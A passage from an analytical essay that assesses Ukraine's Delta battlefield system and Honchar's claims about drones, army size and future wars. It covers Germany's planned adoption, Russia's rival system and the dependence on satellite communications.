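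The German army tried Delta in a drone exercise in October 2026, with Ukrainian instructors and troops from other European countries. On 24 November, Militarnyi's *Німеччина першою отримає від України доступ до системи DELTA* (2026) reported that Germany would be the first country to receive access. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, and Yevhenii Khmara, by then his Ukrainian counterpart, signed a letter of intent to develop the system together and use it in the German forces. Germany will not have access to Ukraine's combat data, and the two countries still have to agree the practical and legal terms. If the plan goes ahead, it will test Honchar's triangle, because Germany will have the technology but will need to develop the people and processes itself.

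### Russia's system, broken links and other wars

Russia is developing its own equivalent of Delta, although Bondar thinks Ukraine still has an edge. This is a serious problem for Honchar's argument. In the example of the ten positions, the smaller army wins because only it has a good view of the battlefield. If both armies have one, the larger army can move its reserves in time, and its size becomes more of an advantage again.

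Honchar's contrast between small and large Soviet armies also assumes that Russia's army stays Soviet. In some ways it has, and Golts (2025) argues in *Adaptation without modernization* that the war has led Russia back to a modified Soviet way of running its forces. But an army can keep old habits of command and still get better at using drones. In August 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that new Russian drones were having some success at battlefield air interdiction, or striking behind the front to stop troops and supplies from reaching it. Ukraine's lead may therefore shrink even if Russia never reforms as Honchar recommends.

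Shared networks also depend on communications that can fail. The Atlantic Council argues that an army cannot coordinate operations or collect data without reliable links similar to Starlink. Aerorozvidka said Starlink was critical to the defence of Kyiv, so Honchar's main example depended on a foreign company's satellites as well as on Delta. Even so, Ukraine is moving some work off the radio. *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) describes an app that lets one operator assign targets to drone crews from a tablet instead of by radio. This saves time while the data link works. When it fails, crews will need another way to receive orders, and the radios and paper maps that Honchar complains about would be a sensible backup.

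Honchar's forecast that future wars will look like this one is his hardest to defend. Dense air defences have kept both sides from using crewed aircraft freely over the front, so drones do work that aircraft might otherwise do. A country that controlled the air could fight quite differently. His advice to keep changing tactics and trying new techniques would still be useful in such a war, but an army that had only copied Ukraine's drone units might be poorly prepared for it.
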